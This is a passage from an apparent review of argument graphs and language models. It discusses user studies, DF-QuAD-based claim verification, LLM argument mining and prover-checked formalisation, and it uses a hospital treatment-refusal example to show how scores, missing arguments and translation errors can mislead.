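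An argument graph might help people judge such reasons, but it might also make weak reasoning look rigorous. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Graphionale* with 204 people who answered questions with help from GPT-5.4. Some saw the model's reasons as a graph of supports and objections, and others saw text based on the same graph. On verbal reasoning, the graph improved trust calibration, meaning that people's trust better matched whether the model was right. The benefit was greater on hard questions and for more analytical people, but participants found the graph more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual reasoning, the graph worsened calibration, but participants found it more engaging.

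Moral and legal disputes are mostly verbal, so the result is mildly encouraging for argument graphs. It also means that a hospital should not choose a format just by asking families which they prefer. Graph size matters too, since large graphs overwhelmed participants in an earlier ten-person design study by Wang and colleagues. One participant suggested three or four layers with three to five nodes in each.

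*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study of graphs that combined the reasoning of several language models. The 18 participants had to find the main step behind the majority's answer and the point where two answers diverged. They were right 82% of the time with graphs, 82% with vote counts and 79% with transcripts of a debate between models. The graphs did not improve understanding, but they saved time, with a median of 3.4 minutes per question against 5.1 for vote counts and 4.4 for transcripts, and 14 participants preferred them. The graphs showed how many of the models' reasoning traces contained each step, but they did not show attacks.

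Neither study let people change the graph and see a new result. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) comes closer to a real exchange, since 184 people argued with an assistant for up to five rounds about whether a fictional venue was suitable. They chose each counterargument from a list of three, whereas the patient's sister had to think of the signed statement herself.

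## Language models that build and check argument graphs

In the case studies so far, people wrote the arguments, drew the links and found the missing premises. This is too slow for a machine that has to give reasons in disputes nobody prepared for, so researchers have turned to language models. A model can write an argument graph, and a fixed rule then computes the verdict from it. A model can also translate a text into formulas so that a theorem prover can check whether the conclusion follows.

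### Graphs that a model writes and scores

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced a system that decides whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of these, which makes seven nodes including the claim.
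2. The model rates how compelling each argument is, and this becomes the argument's base score. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength. Above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

One test claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model Mixtral labelled it false both when answering directly and when reasoning step by step. In the argumentative version, it scored the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75, so the verdict was "true". From a neutral starting score of 0.5, the same two arguments would have raised the claim only to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so Mixtral must have scored the claim itself at about 0.7 before the arguments adjusted it.

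A user who disagrees with a verdict can change an argument's score or add an argument. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The user noticed a fallacy in that argument and lowered its score to 0.5, which changed the verdict to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD such corrections never have the opposite of their intended effect. For instance, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side cannot weaken the claim. A correction can still have no effect, and a mistaken correction can make a correct verdict wrong.

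They tested the system on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The table shows the shallow version's accuracy with two OpenAI models, both now superseded.

| Claims | Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Graph, claim scored by the model | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Multi-step general knowledge | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 74% | 66% |
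| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 62% |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

The graph is about as accurate as the other methods when the model scores the claim itself, but its accuracy falls by seven to nine points when only the written arguments count. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the model's score for the claim, which enters the graph without reasons. A family could see exactly how a verdict followed from the scores, but not why the model assigned them.

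Later systems try to improve the scores or the source of the arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, fix the claim's base score at 0.5 and train a separate scorer on claims with known verdicts. They also add the verdict "uncertain" for final strengths between one third and two thirds. On 750 claims, the small open model Qwen3-8B was right 63.5% of the time when it answered directly, 58.5% with an untrained graph and 67.7% with the trained scorer. On a harder set of 1,746 real-world claims, the figures, averaged over the three verdicts, were 45.4%, 40.6% and 46.0%. Training the model to answer without a graph gave at best 65.9% on the first set and 48.5% on the second, so training made the graph competitive but not clearly better.

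*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* describes ArgEval, a system that takes its arguments from clinical guidelines. A language model lists the treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and writes a general argument graph for each. Every argument has conditions. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves a critical region of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of general functioning. For each patient, the software removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and computes the strength of what remains. ArgEval performed about as well as a reasoning model with a fraction of the computation. Doctors can also compare its arguments with the guidelines, which they could not do with arguments from a model's memory. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive system for argumentative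 reasoning with language models.

### Can models label attack and support?

When people have already written the arguments, a model only has to find them and label the links between them. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 tasks from earlier research. Sixteen of the tasks involve argument mining, which means extracting arguments from text, and four of these ask whether one passage attacks or supports another. GPT-4.1 did best on argument mining, with an average F1 score of 0.597. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels. The average includes tasks such as marking exactly where an argument begins and ends, so it is only a rough guide to how well the model labels attack and support.

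Judging argument quality was harder, with a best score of 0.477, and larger models did little better than small ones. This is a problem for systems that depend on a model's rating of each argument. However, people also disagree about argument quality, so the human labels are an uncertain standard.

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of prompts to find an argument's conclusion, the premises for and against it, unstated premises and undercuts. In one example, the argument is that a college teacher will have to pass every student because the board does not want to lose their fees. The system added the premise that the teacher has to follow the board's priorities. This premise is worth making explicit because a teacher might well reject it.

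On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the system identified 92.5% of the main conclusions and 80.6% of the links between statements that appeared in both its graph and the textbook's. Annotators rated its treatment of undercuts highly, but only eight arguments contained any. The system did much worse on long student essays, where its F1 score for links was below 0.01 from the raw text and 0.23 when it received the correct statements. The first score is so low partly because a statement counted only if its boundaries matched the human annotation exactly. Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that the graphs varied considerably between runs, so a hospital could get different graphs from the same notes.

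Their system does not allow cycles, because a conclusion should not support its own premise. This rule also excludes pairs of arguments that attack each other, such as those from welfare and autonomy when a competent patient refuses treatment. The argumentative language models have the same limitation, since their graphs are trees with the claim at the root. These systems therefore do not need to choose among Dung's semantics, but they cannot represent the disputes for which the choice matters.

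Asking a model to add detail to a graph that people have drawn is less risky, but the model can still add or remove links. *CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add details to the graphs of 402 student essays, such as how much proof each statement needs. A second agent, using the same model, reviewed the results and sent them back for revision. It accepted 34.6% at the first attempt and 91.3% within five rounds. The accepted graphs kept 99.1% of the original links, but about a third of their links were new. Some of the new links may be correct, but a single extra attack can reverse a verdict.

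### Formulas that a model writes and a prover checks

Farjami and colleagues used LogiKEy to test the other approach, in which a prover checks the reasoning. Each item in their dataset, BENR, has premises, a hypothesis and an explanation meant to connect them. Of the 47 bioethical items, 12 derive a single reason from a principle, 3 involve an undercut, 19 involve other conflicts between reasons and 13 concern euthanasia. The non-bioethical items cover classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and relations such as that between obligation and permission.

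The procedure is a loop:

1. A language model translates the item into formulas of a chosen logic and sketches a proof.
2. Isabelle checks that the formulas are well formed and the premises consistent.
3. Isabelle's automatic tools try to prove the hypothesis.
4. If they fail, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

The table shows how often the loop ended with a valid explanation. The logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguishes what someone ideally ought to do from what they ought to do in their actual situation, for instance after breaking a rule.

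| Logic | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8% | 42.7% |
| KD | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| System E | 51.5% | 60.2% |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.8% | 61.2% |

KD, the simplest of the deontic logics, gave the best results, with GPT-4o succeeding on 80 of the 103 items. First-order logic worked better for common sense and the deontic logics for ethics. The more complex logics also led to more malformed formulas. DeepSeek produced them in 19.4% of cases with Carmo and Jones's logic, compared with 3.9% with first-order logic.

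KD nevertheless failed on the case of the confused patient, as did first-order logic and system E. In KD, which rules out conflicting obligations, the model represented "the refusal is a reason not to treat" as a statement unconnected to obligation, and could not reliably restore the connection later. Only Carmo and Jones's logic yielded a proof, because there the model expressed the reasons as conditional obligations.

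Even that proof is of a different argument from the one in the dataset. In the original explanation, confusion undercuts the refusal. The model replaced this with the rule that when a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence. It formalised the rule as "if the refusal is not autonomous, the doctor ought to treat". The formalised rule leads straight from the confusion to the conclusion, much like the premises that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added to their climate arguments. It also has no exception for a patient who signed a refusal last year while well, although that earlier refusal would still count against treatment in the argument graph.

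No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with models newer than GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model. Language models have since become much better at writing formal proofs, including proofs about logic such as those in *Proofs Without Nominals*, so current models would probably produce fewer malformed formulas and find more proofs. But in the patient example, the model also had to preserve the meaning of "undercut", and finding a proof does not show whether it did.

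The newer work closest to normative argument mostly concerns legal rules. *DeonticBench* (2026) provides a reference program in the logic programming language Prolog for every item, so researchers can compare a model's translation with a correct one. It also cites a 2026 finding by Jurayj and colleagues that language models reason better about statutes when they work with a Prolog solver. This is encouraging for statutes, whose rules are already in writing, but in ethical disputes people often disagree about the premises themselves.

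### Valid proofs from wrong formulas

A translation error can pass every check in such a loop. Suppose a hospital rule allows staff to treat a patient who refuses care if the patient is both confused and in danger, but the model writes "or" instead of "and". The formula is well formed and consistent, and a prover can validly derive from it that staff may treat a competent patient who refuses care and is in danger, which the hospital's rule does not allow.

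*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026), on European data protection law, reports that language models write executable logic fluently but often incorrectly. It adds that researchers have mostly treated verification as a technical problem rather than a legal one. Someone who knows the rule has to notice the "or" in the hospital's formula, even if a programmer has confirmed that the formula runs.

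One way to help that person is to compare formalisations by the decisions they produce. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) does this for provisions of EU law formalised by nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the hospital example, the two versions of the rule produce different decisions for two of the four combinations of confusion and danger: the competent patient in danger and the confused patient who is safe. A doctor can judge these cases without reading any logic. But if several models make the same mistake, their decisions will agree and the comparison will not reveal it.

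The text may also lack information that the formula requires. *Law And Order* (2026), on formalising tax law, describes how legal rules become more concrete as legislation leads to regulations and then official guidance. A model that formalises only the statute may have to invent the details found in the guidance. *Know Your Limits* (2026) examines faithfulness when language models solve legal problems themselves and when they translate the problems for a solver. A hospital would need to know about both, since translating a problem is worthwhile only if it prevents more errors than it introduces.

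### Values in the scores and gaps in the graph

Systems that score arguments have a less visible problem, which is that changing one score can reverse the recommendation. Suppose a system must decide whether to treat the competent patient who refuses, and the claim that it should treat starts at 0.5. The model gives 0.9 to the argument that treatment would save the patient's life and 0.8 to the argument from the refusal. The claim's final strength is 0.55, so the system recommends treatment. If the refusal scores 0.95 instead, the final strength is 0.475 and the system recommends against treatment.

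Nobody disputes the facts of this case, so the two scores amount to a judgement about how much autonomy matters compared with saving a life. In a value-based framework, an audience would state this ranking openly. Here the ranking comes from the model's training and appears on screen as a difference of a few hundredths between the strengths of two arguments.

Scores also depend on wording. When Freedman and colleagues had Qwen3-8B score several paraphrases of the same argument, the scores had a variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. This is more than the gap between 0.8 and 0.9, so rewording the refusal could change the recommendation. Training reduced the variance to 0.005 at best.

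Training also made the most accurate scorer a worse guide to which arguments were strong. Freedman and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked arguments in the intended order of quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The untrained model reached 0.878, while the scorer with the best accuracy on the 750 claims reached only 0.709. When the training also rewarded correct ranking and consistency, agreement rose to 0.921, but accuracy on those claims fell from 67.7% to 58.4%. The more accurate system could therefore mislead a user who reads a high score as a sign of a good argument. Training on moral questions poses a further difficulty, because someone would have to supply the "correct" verdicts.

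A missing argument can matter more than any score, and the final score doesn't show that it is missing. In the example of the confused patient, the life-saving benefit has a score of 0.9, the refusal 0.8, and the confusion that attacks the refusal 0.9. The refusal's strength drops to 0.08 and the claim rises to 0.91, which appears to clearly favor treatment. If the model also includes last year's signed statement at 0.95, the claim falls to 0.473 and the system recommends against treatment.

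Asking for arguments on both sides reduces this risk but does not remove it. The original argumentative language models allow only one attacker per argument, so the refusal and the signed statement could not both attack the claim. The model may also leave a side empty, because the prompt lets it write nothing if it finds no convincing argument. Later versions allow any number of arguments but still depend on the model to generate each one.

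### Does the graph help a strong model?

The fairest comparison for an argument-graph method is with a model that gets the same material and answers in plain text. Han and colleagues made this comparison on 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six collections of debates, including arguments before the US Supreme Court and discussions about deleting Wikipedia articles. Each question was about the outcome, such as whether the petitioner won. Their method writes arguments from the perspective of each speaker in the transcript and scores an argument's strength separately from its relevance to its target. It can take the claim's starting score from Perplexity Decider, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers.

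| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argumentative language model | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, direct answer | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Perplexity Decider, direct answer | 77.0% |
| New graph method, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| New graph method, starting score from Perplexity Decider | 78.4% |

The older graph method did much worse than asking the model directly. The new method did best, but it answered only 31 more questions correctly than Perplexity Decider alone. Without Perplexity Decider's starting score, it was about as good as a direct answer. The graph helped most when Perplexity Decider was unsure. When Perplexity Decider's confidence was at least 80%, the graph corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33. On the Supreme Court cases, taking the majority of five plain answers was 83.6% accurate, compared with 81.0% for the full graph method.

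One result does favour formal rules. Han and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to produce the verdict from the generated arguments. It was right 73.9% of the time with the arguments as text and 75.1% when it was also given the graph and all the scores, while DF-QuAD reached 78.4% with the same information. If a system has already built and scored a graph, calculating the verdict with a formal rule seems better than having a model judge from the graph.

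Graphs also helped when sources contradicted one another. In one fact-checking question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to say whether eating a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. Working from five retrieved passages, it answered yes. Han and colleagues then represented conflicts between passages as attacks by the more credible on the less credible, and told the model which passages were in the grounded extension. A passage attributing the tear to vomiting defeated a headline about a burn, and the model correctly answered no. But in 73% to 94% of the questions, depending on the dataset, the grounded extension contained every passage, so it did not help the model choose between them.

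These tests measure whether a system can identify a true claim or predict who won, and a debater can win with bad reasons. They also contain little moral argument. Freedman and colleagues removed candidates that contained the word "should" to keep opinions out of their 750 claims. Farjami and colleagues used moral questions, but they compared logics with one another, not with a model reasoning in plain text. The most important comparison for the patient's family would run a current model on the same moral cases with and without a graph, and record how often people notice a missing argument or a ranking of values they reject.
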